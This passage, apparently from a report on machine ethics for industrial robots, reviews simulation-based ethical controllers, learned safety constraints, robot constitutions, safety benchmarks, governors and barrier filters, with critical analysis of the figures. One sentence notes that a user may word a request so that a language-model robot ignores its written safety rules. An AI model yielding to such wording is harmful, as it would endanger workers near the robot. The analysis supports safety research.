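The simulations run in a *digital twin*, a model of the plant that is kept up to date with sensor data. For the robot in the doorway, the twin might compare stopping there with driving on for three metres, and estimate how many people each would delay. If driving on clears the exit, the robot drives on, breaking the rule about stopping. The system can therefore override a rule that is normally a hard constraint when rules conflict.

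When a simulation has influenced a decision, the controller records how it reached that decision before it acts. Engineers can later review the record, turn the new situation into a known one and update every system in the fleet. This review is important because Trentesaux and Karnouskos want the controller to fall back on default behaviours as rarely as possible. The record may also serve as evidence of who was at fault. The design doesn't call for a record of decisions made without simulation, although following a badly written rule can injure someone just as easily.

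The system's response depends on how it classifies the situation. If the software mistakes a person lying behind a pallet for a dropped coat, it treats the situation as normal and never applies the ethical rules or runs the simulations. Trentesaux and Karnouskos suggest training the system off-line on automatically generated scenarios, including dilemmas, which might expose some of these mistakes. Their two case studies both start from a correct classification, so they don't test this step.

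### Two fires and a burning train

The factory in the case study tracks the positions of 37 workers. Its designers considered only a single fire, but two break out at the same time. The controller has no rule for this, so it simulates four default behaviours. In the usual procedure, the system sounds the alarm, opens all the doors and leaves people to find the closest exit. In the other three, it sounds the alarm and advises everyone to leave by the same door, which is the west, east or north door depending on the behaviour.

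The second case is a driverless train with 90 passengers that catches fire in a tunnel. A rule requires the train to stop in an emergency but doesn't specify where. If the train stops at once, passengers have to escape through the tunnel. If it drives on, the fire spreads through the coaches while the doors are shut, but passengers have time to move towards them. The designers therefore allow three stopping points, and the twin simulates each.

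| Case | Option | Casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Factory, 37 workers | Sound the alarm and open all doors | 9 |
| | Send everyone west | 5 |
| | Send everyone east | 25 |
| | Send everyone north | 16 |
| Train, 90 passengers | Stop at once | 27 |
| | Stop at the end of the tunnel | 6 |
| | Stop 300 metres beyond the tunnel | 7 |

The controller sends the workers west and stops the train at the end of the tunnel.

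### How far to trust the simulations

Trentesaux and Karnouskos say that readers should not take the figures literally, since the simulations are meant to illustrate the design. Their fire model is simple, and the simulated people only react to what is around them. The injury model counts anyone exposed to more than a certain temperature as dead and everyone else as saved. Trentesaux and Karnouskos mention that passengers may choke in the tunnel, but neither smoke nor an injury such as a broken leg affects the count.

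The paper gives one figure for each option and no range. If each person's survival were an independent event with the odds that the simulation implies, the number of casualties on the train would typically vary by roughly 2.5 from one fire to the next. The difference between 6 and 7 is therefore too small to show which stopping point is better. The difference between 27 and 6 is more than four times what chance would typically produce.

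For the factory, the difference between 9 and 5 is only about 1.2 times the typical effect of chance. The comparison between advice and a plain alarm matters most here, but it is much weaker than the train comparison. In a real fire, one blocked corridor can trap a whole group, so chance probably matters even more than it does in this calculation.

Trentesaux and Karnouskos warn that a faulty sensor could also lead the controller to give advice that makes matters worse. By their figures, if an error made it send everyone east, 25 people would die instead of 5. If this happened in one fire out of five, the average would be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 9 deaths, the same as with the plain alarm. Any higher error rate would make the advice worse than none, and sensors are more likely to fail during a fire than on an ordinary day.

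The simulation assumes that every worker follows the advice. Real workers may distrust it or go back for a colleague. Those who ignore it would presumably fare about as well as with a plain alarm, so the advice would probably still help overall, but by less than the simulation shows.

The totals also don't show who dies, as in the earlier example of ten people near a fire. A worker next to the east door might escape under the plain alarm but die obeying the instruction to go west. Someone who thinks in terms of rules may see a serious difference between failing to rescue a person and directing that person into danger. The simulation also doesn't test gentler options, such as showing everyone which exits are blocked, or a plan that sends different people to different doors.

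Comparing the train controller with stopping at once makes it look better than it might in practice. According to Trentesaux and Karnouskos, human conductors already use their judgement about where to stop. The 27 deaths therefore show the harm a rigid automatic rule could cause, but are little evidence of how the controller compares with a good conductor.

Better models would help. *Digital Twin and Agentic AI for Wild Fire Disaster Management* (Morsali and Khajavi, 2026) proposes a wildfire platform that combines a digital twin with AI agents. The behaviour of people inside a burning building remains hard to model. *First steps toward behavioral models for fire evacuation simulations* (2026) simulates it with machine learning, but presents the work as an initial attempt.

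### A robot that predicts who will get hurt

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a *consequence engine*, a simulator that runs alongside a robot's normal controller all the time, not only when rules fail. For each action the robot could take next, it predicts what will happen to the robot and to the people nearby, and scores the danger to each of them. A score of 0 means safe, 4 a low-speed collision and 10 a fall into a hole. In one example, a person is walking towards a hole without noticing it.

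| Robot's next action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The robot then picks an action that is safe for itself if the person is equally safe whatever it does. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here an ordinary safety system would have stood still, but the robot moves ahead and to the right and bumps into the person before they reach the hole.

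Winfield and colleagues tested the idea with small wheeled robots in an arena about two metres wide. The hole was virtual, and other robots stood in for people. These stand-ins could not detect the hole, but they steered away from obstacles, so the ethical robot could save one by getting in its way. Every half second, a laptop simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible actions. In the simulation, each stand-in kept moving in a straight line at the same speed, but frequent updates corrected most of the resulting error.

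With one stand-in, the robot succeeded every time. With two heading for the hole at once, it saved at least one in about 58% of 33 runs, including both in 9%, and saved neither in the rest. In one run, the engine rated both dangers equally, so the robot tried to help both and reached neither in time. When it did save one, small differences in where and when the robots started had often broken the tie.

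Winfield and colleagues could have added a tie-breaking rule, but decided against it because they thought the choice should rest on ethical grounds rather than engineering ones. However, the robot always saved a single stand-in, so even a random choice, made early and kept, would probably have saved one of the two in most of the runs where it saved neither. Leaving out such a rule would also have consequences in a factory, because the robot will still act in some way while ethicists are deciding whom it should help first.

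In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rewrote the engine as a series of filters so that they could check its decisions formally. The first filter keeps the actions with the lowest total danger to people, and the next keeps those with the lowest danger to robots. Adding up the danger lets the engine deal with several people, but small harms can then outweigh a large one, as with the added penalties described earlier. With the scores above, the robot would let one person fall into the hole to spare three others a low-speed bump.

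A more immediate problem with using the engine in a factory is that a loaded vehicle could seriously injure a worker by bumping into them to stop them stepping off a loading dock. The bump would also break the rule in Trentesaux and Caillaud's table that an AGV always stops in front of operators. People are less predictable than the stand-ins and might step the wrong way to avoid the vehicle. Sounding a horn would be a safer first response, and the engine could choose it if an engineer included it among the possible actions.

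### Principles learned from agreed cases

In the consequence engine, engineers choose the scores. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson start instead from cases in which ethicists agree on the right action. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes their software, which looks for a general principle that fits all these cases. They think machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree, but they expect such disagreement to be limited, since people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other.

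The main example is a car that can take control from its driver. For each case, an ethicist rates how well each action fulfils duties such as staying in the lane or respecting the driver's choices. The software subtracts the ratings of the worse action from those of the better one.

In the first case, a driver changes to a clear lane to avoid an object. The car should leave the driver in control, which scores 2 points higher than taking control on respect for the driver and the same on everything else. In the second, a driver keeps drifting out of the lane for no visible reason. The car should take control, which scores 2 points higher than leaving the driver in control on staying in the lane, but 2 points lower on respect for the driver.

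The software starts with a principle so loose that it accepts every answer. It then raises the minimum scores until the principle rejects the wrong answers, and adds an alternative condition if this also excludes a right one. After two cases, the result is:

*prefer A to B if (lane ≥ −1 and respect ≥ −1) or lane ≥ 1*

Here, *lane* and *respect* are how many more points A scores than B on each duty. The car may override the driver only if this clearly improves lane-keeping.

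If two cases have identical ratings but ethicists want a different answer for each, the software detects the contradiction. The ethicists then have to name a duty they left out or use a finer rating scale. The software can also trace each part of a principle back to the cases it came from, so a factory using the method could show a worker why a robot acted as it did. *Toward ensuring ethical behavior from autonomous systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) adds that a principle stored in one place is easier to audit and extend.

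A principle can fit every case so far and still be badly wrong about the next one. In the car example, two more cases bring in speeding, collisions and harm to people, and the principle becomes:

*prefer A to B if lane ≥ 1, or collision ≥ 1, or (lane ≥ −1 and respect ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −3)*

In a later case in the same paper, a person is in front of the car and the driver isn't braking. Leaving the driver in control scores 2 points higher on respect and 2 points lower on preventing harm, and the other ratings are equal. This meets the last condition, so under the principle, the car should leave the driver in control and hit the person. Once an ethicist enters this case with the right answer, the software has to revise the principle. But someone must think of the case first, which is difficult because people can't foresee every situation, and that is also why rules run out.

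The Andersons tested the method with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, which compares the software's judgements with those of ethicists. The ethicists agreed with the software on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%. This suggests that the software can extend expert opinion to new cases fairly well. The test doesn't show that the people affected would agree with the experts, or that a robot's sensors could measure something like respect for a person's choices. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz later used the approach in a simulated and a real robot for elderly care (*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, 2018).

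The three designs could behave differently in the factory with two fires. Trentesaux and Karnouskos's controller would choose the exit with the fewest predicted deaths. A consequence engine would do much the same, but might be slow to act if two groups of workers were in equal danger and no plan could save both. The Andersons hold that the system should not decide if ethicists disagree about sending someone away from the nearest exit to save others. It would presumably just sound the alarm if there were no time to consult anyone.

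### Should machines reason about ethics at all?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, think that researchers have not given a good reason to build artificial moral agents. They define these as robots that reason about moral questions beyond safety and security, without live human input. They point out that people already have ways to deal with dangerous technology. A lift door has a sensor so that it doesn't close on anyone, and nobody uses a chainsaw in a nursery. If every machine that could harm someone needed moral reasoning, kettles would need it as well as industrial robots.

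Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also distinguish between working in a morally important situation and having a moral role. The AI system Corti listens to emergency calls and estimates whether the caller is at risk of a heart attack. Lives depend on the call, but the human operator makes the decision. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend limiting where people use machines that are too complex to predict. They suggest calling these machines "safe robots", because the word "moral" can make people believe that a robot cares about them. They also want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

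Their argument works better for factories than for public roads, because an employer controls the building. It can put a barrier between pickers and the delivery robot, schedule deliveries during breaks or add another emergency exit. These measures protect people without requiring software to weigh one person's interests against another's.

In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Poulsen, Byford and colleagues reply to each of these points, often disagreeing with one another. One of them, Fabio Fossa, argues that if a task requires moral judgement when a person does it, automating the task hands that judgement to the machine, even if the designers ignore the moral side. Corti doesn't contradict this, because people still do the main task. Designers could program a machine to freeze whenever a moral question comes up, but it would no longer work autonomously, and freezing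 can be dangerous, as the train in the tunnel shows.

Fossa also argues that safe behaviour can be wrong. A care robot might feed a patient who has decided to stop eating, even if the feeding carries no risk of injury. A less dramatic example from a factory is a monitoring system that shows a worker's error rate to colleagues.

Alejandro Rosas, another contributor, thinks that designers' rules are enough for machines with a narrow range of tasks, and that the law should settle how such machines handle dilemmas. Only machines that can reason about any subject and move freely would need moral reasoning of their own. By this standard, a delivery robot with fixed routes and tasks doesn't need moral reasoning.

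Even Winfield, who helped build the consequence engine, doubts that it is wise to use explicitly ethical robots in the real world. In 2019, Winfield wrote that only a few laboratory prototypes existed, and that practical versions would need public consultation and tougher testing than other robots. Winfield still argues that these machines are more than safe. Someone who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole has done something good as well as safe, because they meant to help. Although a robot has no intentions, it can carry out its designers' good intentions. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* argues instead that artificial agents cannot be moral even if they behave just like a virtuous person, because they lack the experience needed to act for the right reasons.

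Poulsen proposes a compromise in which a machine may make ethical choices only within a safe design, so safety always comes first. For example, an autonomous wheelchair could let an impatient user steer, out of respect for their independence, but take back control if they were about to hit someone. This compromise would suit factories, but it would rule out the consequence engine's distinctive action, bumping into a person to save them.

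Trentesaux and Karnouskos use the fire-alarm dilemma described earlier to make a different argument for building ethical behaviour into machines. They think that leaving out available guidance is also an ethical choice, so designers should have to justify leaving ethics out as well as putting it in.

However, the argument is about what designers owe to workers, and it doesn't show that the machine itself has to reason about ethics. Safety engineers could simulate hundreds of fires in advance and install exit signs that change depending on where the fire is. They could also replace the train's rule with "stop at the end of the tunnel". Trentesaux and Karnouskos expect the controller's records to lead to better rules of this kind.

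A designer may also have good reasons to leave out the guidance. It requires the system to track everyone's location, and Trentesaux and Karnouskos acknowledge the paradox that ethical behaviour could depend on spying on workers. If the sensors are unreliable, or if managers are likely to use the location data to check who takes long breaks, a plain alarm with well-marked exits may be easier to defend.

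Advance planning cannot cover every fire, and people have no time to deliberate during one. If software gives advice in an unforeseen emergency, it must use a criterion that people chose beforehand, such as the fewest deaths. It matters more to workers whether they had a say in that criterion, and whether it allows the software to put one person in greater danger to protect others, than whether this is called moral reasoning or safety engineering. Under Poulsen's compromise, a factory could let a controller recommend an exit but never let a vehicle hit someone because a simulation predicted a worse outcome otherwise.

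## How can a robot that learns be held to ethical limits?

The ethical controllers described so far contain rules or danger scores that an engineer wrote and can change. An engineer can't write a rule into a learned policy in the same way, because the policy is usually a neural network, a long series of additions and multiplications. A computer has adjusted the network's numbers, called weights, until the results match recorded examples or earn a high score in practice. The robot's speed near people depends on a great many weights, and the same weights also affect how it grips a box.

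The problem is most acute in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movement. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's latest model of this kind, which can control an entire humanoid. A separate reasoning model communicates with people, splits a job into steps, passes them to the model that moves the robot, and tracks progress.

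Engineers often train these models by *behaviour cloning*, which means recording demonstrations of a task and adjusting the weights until the model's movements match them. A model trained this way can still collide with things even if none of its demonstrations contained a collision. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in simulation after training them on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. In the hardest test of reaching around a human hand, the best model completed the task safely in 51.3% of trials and collided in 10%. A conventional motion planner, given information about the scene that the models lacked, succeeded in 87% and never collided. Increasing the demonstrations per task from 50 to 500 reduced the model's collisions only from 12.7% to 10%.

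The cause may lie in how robots respond to people they have detected. *Act on What You See*, a study of robots that move among pedestrians, finds that trained models distinguish people from objects in their internal calculations, but that behaviour cloning fails to turn this information into suitable movements. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to impose limits during and after training.

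### Penalties during training

In reinforcement learning, a robot practises a task, usually in simulation, and a program adjusts its weights to favour actions that earn a high score. Constrained training adds a budget for harm, as in the constrained decision process described earlier, and subtracts a penalty from the score:

*score = task reward − λ × safety cost*

After each round of practice, the program raises the penalty λ if the average safety cost is over budget and lowers it if the cost is under budget.

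In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this method to train a robot to find and fetch objects in simulated homes. The homes contained hazards such as hot stoves, fragile objects crowded together and knives balanced on table edges, and each violation carried a one-point penalty.

| Task | Average safety cost, trained only to succeed | Average safety cost, constrained training | Success rate, before and after adding the constraint |
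|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.4 | 1.9 | 82% and 87% |
| Pick it up | 7.1 | 0.4 | 91% and 93% |
| Find it and pick it up | 43.4 | 8.1 | 61% and 64% |

The constraint reduced the total penalty by 84% without making the robot less useful. When the task was impossible, the unconstrained robot accumulated an average of 72 penalty points per attempt, often through repeated collisions, while the constrained robot accumulated 2.2. A factory robot that cannot find its crate should likewise stop searching before it damages something.

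However, Zhang and colleagues set the budget at 20% of the cost that the unconstrained robot had incurred. This is a practical training target, but it depends on how reckless the comparison robot was and not on how much harm anyone would accept. The training environment mattered too. When the team trained the robot to find objects in single rooms without the special hazards, its average cost was 5.0 instead of 1.9. (Whether training data cover the situations a robot will meet is a question for the audit of data.)

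A limit on average violations can also hide rare but serious ones. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) train a second network, called a safety critic, to estimate whether the robot can still avoid a violation from its current position. If it can, training rewards only progress on the task; otherwise, training pushes the robot only towards safety. This avoids having to decide how much speed would make up for a given danger.

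The critic needs a danger score for every camera image. A language model that can read images supplies the scores by rating, for example, how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is heading towards it and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre.

In five simulated tasks, the share of runs that reached the goal without any violation was on average 13 percentage points higher with Tayal and Nambi's method than with SafeVLA's. Tayal and Nambi report that the safety cost fell by 57%, although the five reductions in their results table average about 47%. The remaining risk is large, as a small wheeled robot in a cluttered room completed only 54% of its runs without a violation.

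The method has not yet been tested on physical robots. Its critic also has to learn from situations near the boundary between safe and unsafe, and Tayal and Nambi note that these are hard to collect where unsafe events are very rare. Such events are very rare in most well-run factories, so engineers would probably have to simulate near misses.

### Ratings from people

Some requirements are easier to recognise than to define. A picker may not know how many centimetres of space a passing robot should leave but can tell when one comes too close. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* uses such judgements. People rate the robot's behaviour or choose the better of two movements, and a program converts their answers into the score that the robot learns to maximise.

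Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reviewed 20 studies that trained robots with this method and measured the effects on both robots and people. They cite only three for industrial roles. Ten were pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants, and the larger studies did not recruit people representative of the intended users. Only one study measured how safe people felt.

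The researchers then ran an experiment in a virtual-reality workshop, where 44 participants sorted objects from crates that a humanoid robot delivered. As they worked, participants gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to show whether the robot had kept enough distance from others. One group could give feedback at any time, while the other received a prompt after every third crate.

| | Participants chose when to answer | Prompt after every third crate |
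|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 21 |
| Average number of answers per person | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Average share of positive answers | 78% | 93% |

The prompts produced more data without a measurable increase in mental workload, but the answers were less informative. Feedback that people volunteered corresponded much better to their later questionnaire answers about how safe they had felt. A robot trained on the prompted answers would have received almost no signal that anything was wrong.

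Coroiu and colleagues suggest that the prompts may have encouraged positive answers because they appeared just after a task was completed. The wording may have mattered too. The robot made a safety stop whenever it came within a metre of someone, so participants could consider the distance "sufficient" even if they disliked it. The experiment compared ways to collect feedback and did not retrain the robot with the results. The participants came from the researchers' own institute, not a factory.

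The researchers excluded another four people who completed the experiment without giving feedback. A robot that learns from voluntary ratings would also get no information from such people, who in a factory could include workers who fear that a supervisor will see their complaints. If nine workers are comfortable with a robot passing at half a metre and one is frightened, the robot can also earn a high average rating while continuing to frighten that person. Setting a minimum distance for everyone, and using ratings only to choose among larger distances, would limit the harm.

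Some of the reviewed studies took feedback from cameras, other sensors or brain signals instead of buttons. In an EU workplace, this could breach the ban on inferring emotions, so buttons are legally safer as well as simpler.

### Principles in plain language

In 2009, roboticists explained why they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a robot: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall this remark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* and argue that language models have made it possible to give a robot rules written in English. A *robot constitution* is a list of rules in ordinary language that engineers include in the model's prompt, the text it receives before it responds.

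Before the robot acts, the model receives the constitution, a camera image and the proposed instruction, and judges whether the instruction breaks a rule. It can also name the rule and suggest a safer alternative. Given an instruction to leave a kitchen with the stove on, one model cited a rule about fire hazards and proposed turning the stove off first.

Few people could write rules for every such hazard, so Sermanet and colleagues generated rules from photographs and hospital injury reports. Software edited pictures of ordinary rooms to add a danger, such as a small child beside the robot. It then wrote desirable and undesirable instructions for each scene, along with rules against the undesirable ones. Another program amended the rules to handle difficult cases, which raised one constitution, or set of rules, from 68.7% to 80.6% agreement with human judgements. The best constitution agreed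 with people only 84.3% of the time.

Workers can read a constitution, so a works council could object to a rule or add one, such as "do not pass a tool to someone who is looking away", without understanding neural networks. But the rules are only part of the text the model processes. The model can misjudge the scene, and a user may be able to word a request so that the model ignores the rules.

### Can the models recognise danger?

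Researchers use *semantic safety* benchmarks to test whether a model understands which actions are dangerous. The best-known series is ASIMOV. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested the leading models of September 2025 on the second version. Given written descriptions of risky situations, the three largest models picked the most likely injury from four options 92.3% of the time on average, but they did worse with video.

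The models had even more difficulty applying the limits of a particular robot body. A model that correctly identifies heavy boxes as a danger to people can still choose one that its own robot would drop. In one type of question, the prompt states how much the robot can lift, and the model has to point to the objects in a picture that it may pick up. Across all questions about physical limits, models pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

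Those models are now more than a year old. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports significant gains in following safety instructions and in tests involving people nearby. A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests how the reasoning model directs the robot. According to Parada, it measures whether the model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when uncertain.

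In other benchmarks, models detect open threats more easily than hidden ones. Cui, Zhang and colleagues tested two robot reasoning models on three kinds of dangerous instruction. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80% of the openly malicious instructions, 40% of those with a physical hazard and 20% of those containing a subtle trap. RynnBrain-CoP, which reasons explicitly before answering, refused 56%, 72% and 36% respectively. These figures cover only dangerous instructions, so a model that refused every request would score 100%.

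A useful factory robot also has to respond appropriately after it recognises a hazard. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) criticises tests that require only a yes-or-no answer. Its benchmark of 1,632 tasks includes longer sequences of events and distinguishes situations where the robot can recover alone from those where a person has to intervene.

Even a perfect score on ASIMOV-Agentic would not be enough to approve a robot for a factory. *ARC* (2026) argues that the benchmark tests how a model behaves but does not certify a complete system or establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site. Google DeepMind has designed its models to stop when someone enters their operating area, but *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes this feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits safety-critical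 uses, including any in which a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. A factory can let the model choose which part to pick up, but it needs separate safeguards to protect people.

### A governor that reads the task

Some researchers add a separate component to stop the robot. In *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026) propose one for robot arms. It is "neuro-symbolic" because it combines a neural network with explicit rules. The network is DistilBERT, a small language model, which they trained on ETHICS, a collection of sentences about everyday actions that people consider acceptable or unacceptable.

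The governor reads a written description of the task and estimates the probability that it is unsafe. It then calculates a risk score:

*risk = 0.6 × probability unsafe + 0.2 × uncertainty + 0.2 × variance*

Uncertainty is 1 minus the probability of the more likely answer. Variance measures how far apart the probabilities of the two answers are. If the risk is below a threshold, the arm carries out the task; otherwise, it moves to a safe position. The paper doesn't give a value for the threshold.

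All three terms in the formula depend on the same probability, though they appear to measure different kinds of evidence. The table uses the sample variance, the version that fits the range of scores in the paper.

| Probability unsafe | First term | Uncertainty term | Variance term | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 |
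| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The variance term is largest when the network is most certain, so it partly cancels the uncertainty term. A task to which the network assigns zero probability of being unsafe still receives 0.10 points for risk. The two extra terms make the formula look more cautious, but the risk score still always rises with the probability, so any threshold on the score stops the same tasks as some threshold on the probability alone. For example, a risk threshold of 0.40 stops every task with at least a 50% probability of being unsafe.

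The results of the classification test are mixed:

| | Governor's network classed it as acceptable | Governor's network classed it as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Actually acceptable | 1,173 | 324 |
| Actually unsafe | 419 | 866 |

It classified 2,039 of the 2,782 cases correctly, or about 73%. Labeling every case acceptable would have been correct 54% of the time. It missed 419 of the 1,285 unsafe cases, about a third, and raised false alarms in 22% of the acceptable ones. A lower threshold would catch more unsafe cases but also cause more unnecessary stops.

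Training also made the network's probabilities less reliable on new cases. The loss, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the right answers, fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05 on the training sentences. On sentences kept aside for validation, it rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75, well above the 0.69 that would result from answering "50% unsafe" every time. The network had memorised its examples and was giving high probabilities to wrong answers. This is a serious fault because the system bases its risk score on those probabilities.

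Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut acknowledge the overfitting but consider it consistent with a conservative safety filter. The figures don't support this. A conservative filter would stop too many acceptable cases and miss few unsafe ones, but this filter had a higher error rate on unsafe cases than on acceptable ones.

The governor also has no information about the scene. "Move the crate to the bench" gets the same score whether the bench is empty or someone's hand is resting on it. The researchers intend the governor to judge a task's purpose and work alongside physical safety controllers. In that role, a better-trained version might catch an instruction such as "throw the wrench to Ben". They plan to add cameras and sensors that detect people nearby, but so far they have tested the governor only on task descriptions for a simulated arm. Its training on everyday morality gives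 little reason to expect it to understand payloads, pinch points or chemicals.

### A filter that corrects movements

A filter based on *control barrier functions* checks each movement instead of the instruction. An engineer defines a quantity *h* that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter then changes the model's command as little as possible:

*choose the command closest to the model's, subject to dh/dt ≥ −α × h*

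Here, *dh/dt* is how fast *h* changes, and α is a positive number that sets how quickly the robot may approach the edge. Suppose an arm must stay at least half a metre from a person's hand, so *h* is the distance minus 0.5 metres, and α is 2 per second. The model outputs an approach speed of 0.8 metres per second.

| Distance to the hand | *h* | Fastest permitted approach | What the filter does |
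|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s | Leaves the command unchanged |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m | 0.2 m/s | Slows the arm to 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 | Stops the approach |

If the hand is 0.6 metres from the arm and moving towards it at 0.3 metres per second, the arm has to back away at 0.1 metres per second. As long as the measurements are right and the motors can carry out the corrected commands, the distance never falls below 0.5 metres, even if the model was badly trained.

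*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds such a filter, called AEGIS, to an existing vision-language-action model without retraining it. A language model that can process images identifies the object most likely to get in the way. Other software locates the object with depth cameras, then encloses the object and the robot's gripper in separate ellipsoids, egg-like shapes that make the distance between the two easy to calculate. The correction takes less than half a millisecond per step.

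The team tested the filter in 1,600 simulated episodes with household objects as obstacles. When the gripper could move but not rotate, the robot avoided all collisions in 77.9% of episodes, compared with 18.7% without the filter. When the gripper could also rotate, the figures were 68.9% and 17.1%. The robot also completed more tasks with the filter, because it no longer knocked over objects that then blocked its way.

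Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the software identifies the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose both. The remaining collisions happened mainly because the software chose the wrong object, misjudged its position or underestimated its size. The filter covers only the gripper, so another part of the arm could still hit something. The team tried the system on a real arm in a laboratory but left fast-moving obstacles for future work, and a worker's hand is harder to track than a milk carton on a table.

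A filter can also put the robot in positions that its training didn't cover. Hu and colleagues observed that after the filter lifted the arm over an obstacle, the model sometimes behaved erratically and failed to finish the task. In one of Tayal and Nambi's navigation tests, an existing method that adds a barrier filter to a trained model had the lowest safety cost but completed only 24% of runs without a violation, compared with 68% for their training method. Training a model to avoid danger gives the filter less to correct.

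Not every danger can be measured as a distance. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a filter that learns *h* from data to prevent a real robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag. Learning *h* lets filters address more kinds of harm, but a learned *h* can be wrong, so the mathematics alone no longer guarantees a safe result.

### What each method can guarantee

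| Method | What it can offer | Main condition or weakness | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained training | Fewer violations on average | Similar situations to those in training | Simulated homes and rooms, one laboratory robot |
| Human feedback | Behaviour closer to what raters want | Honest, timely ratings from the people affected | Mostly small pilots; feedback collection in a virtual workshop |
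| Written principles | Rules that people can read and change | The model has to understand and follow them | Mainly text, images and video |
| Neuro-symbolic governor | A check on the task before it starts | Missed a third of unsafe cases; no view of the scene | Text and a simulated arm |
| Barrier filter | No crossing of a defined physical limit | Correct sensing and a robot that can carry out the correction | Simulation and laboratory arms |

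None of these experiments took place in a working factory. The virtual workshop comes closest to factory work, but its robot used ordinary navigation software. Farrell and colleagues' warehouse experiments, described earlier, also combined learning with barrier functions, but they don't show how such a system performs over months of shifts.

Only the barrier filter can offer a guarantee for each movement, and only for limits that an engineer can define and a sensor can measure. It is therefore the best of these methods for preventing contact between a robot arm and a worker beside it. Constrained training can reduce how often the filter intervenes, and ratings can help choose a comfortable distance above the minimum. Written principles are better suited to instructions whose dangers nobody could list in advance.

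The choice of sensors also has legal consequences. AEGIS uses neural networks to decide which object to avoid, so a similar filter that protects people might count as a learned safety component under the EU's Machinery Regulation and need outside assessment. A conventional laser scanner that triggers a stop at a fixed distance avoids that problem but will stop the robot more often.

A factory can meet some ethical requirements without training the model. If a robot must never disclose an operator's performance, denying it access to the performance data is more reliable than any penalty or constitution.

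## Can the data and training be checked against an ethical requirement?

An auditor can check a neural network against a rule such as "stop for people" by examining the examples engineers used to train it and by testing the finished system, although nobody can find the rule itself among the network's weights. It helps to begin with the requirement and work out which data are needed, because an auditor who begins with the data will check only the situations that someone happened to record.

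### From a sentence to a test

Trentesaux and Caillaud's table includes the rule that an intelligent AGV always stops in front of operators. A factory might widen it to "the vehicle always stops for a person", since visitors need protection too. The wording still leaves decisions to make. A mechanic who lies under a machine with only their boots in the aisle is surely a person. "Always" cannot include someone who steps out just in front of a moving vehicle, because no brake works instantly. A version that engineers can test might read:

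*if any part of a person is in the vehicle's path and beyond its braking distance, the vehicle stops before touching them*

They can then trace this requirement through the data.

| Step | Decision for this vehicle | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What the sensors must observe | Any visible body part in the path | The camera sits too high to show someone on the floor |
| What the training data must contain | People standing, kneeling, lying and partly hidden, in the plant's own clothing and light | All the recordings come from the day shift |
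| How annotators label it | A box around every visible body part, even a single hand | Annotators skip hands, so the network learns to ignore them |
| When the software reports a person | Whenever its confidence exceeds a threshold | Engineers raise the threshold to avoid needless stops |
| What counts as a pass | No failure to stop in a set number of encounters | Testers count video frames as encounters |

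Labelling mistakes are hard to find later because annotators usually follow the same instructions for the training data and the test data. If those instructions leave out single hands, a network that ignores them can still get a perfect test score.

A detector's miss rate also depends heavily on its confidence threshold. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight person detectors on street images. One, the general-purpose YOLOv12-S, missed 6% of pedestrians with no threshold, 20% at a threshold of 0.25 and 62% at 0.75. A low threshold catches more people but also makes a vehicle stop for objects mistaken for people, such as a coat on a hook. A buyer therefore learns very little from a supplier's miss rate without knowing the threshold.

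These figures count misses in single images, but a vehicle takes many images as it approaches someone. If it missed the person in 5% of images at random, it would almost never miss them in ten in a row. But if the person's posture causes the misses, that cause is present in all ten images, and the vehicle may drive on. The pass criterion therefore has to count misses over whole encounters.

### Who gets missed

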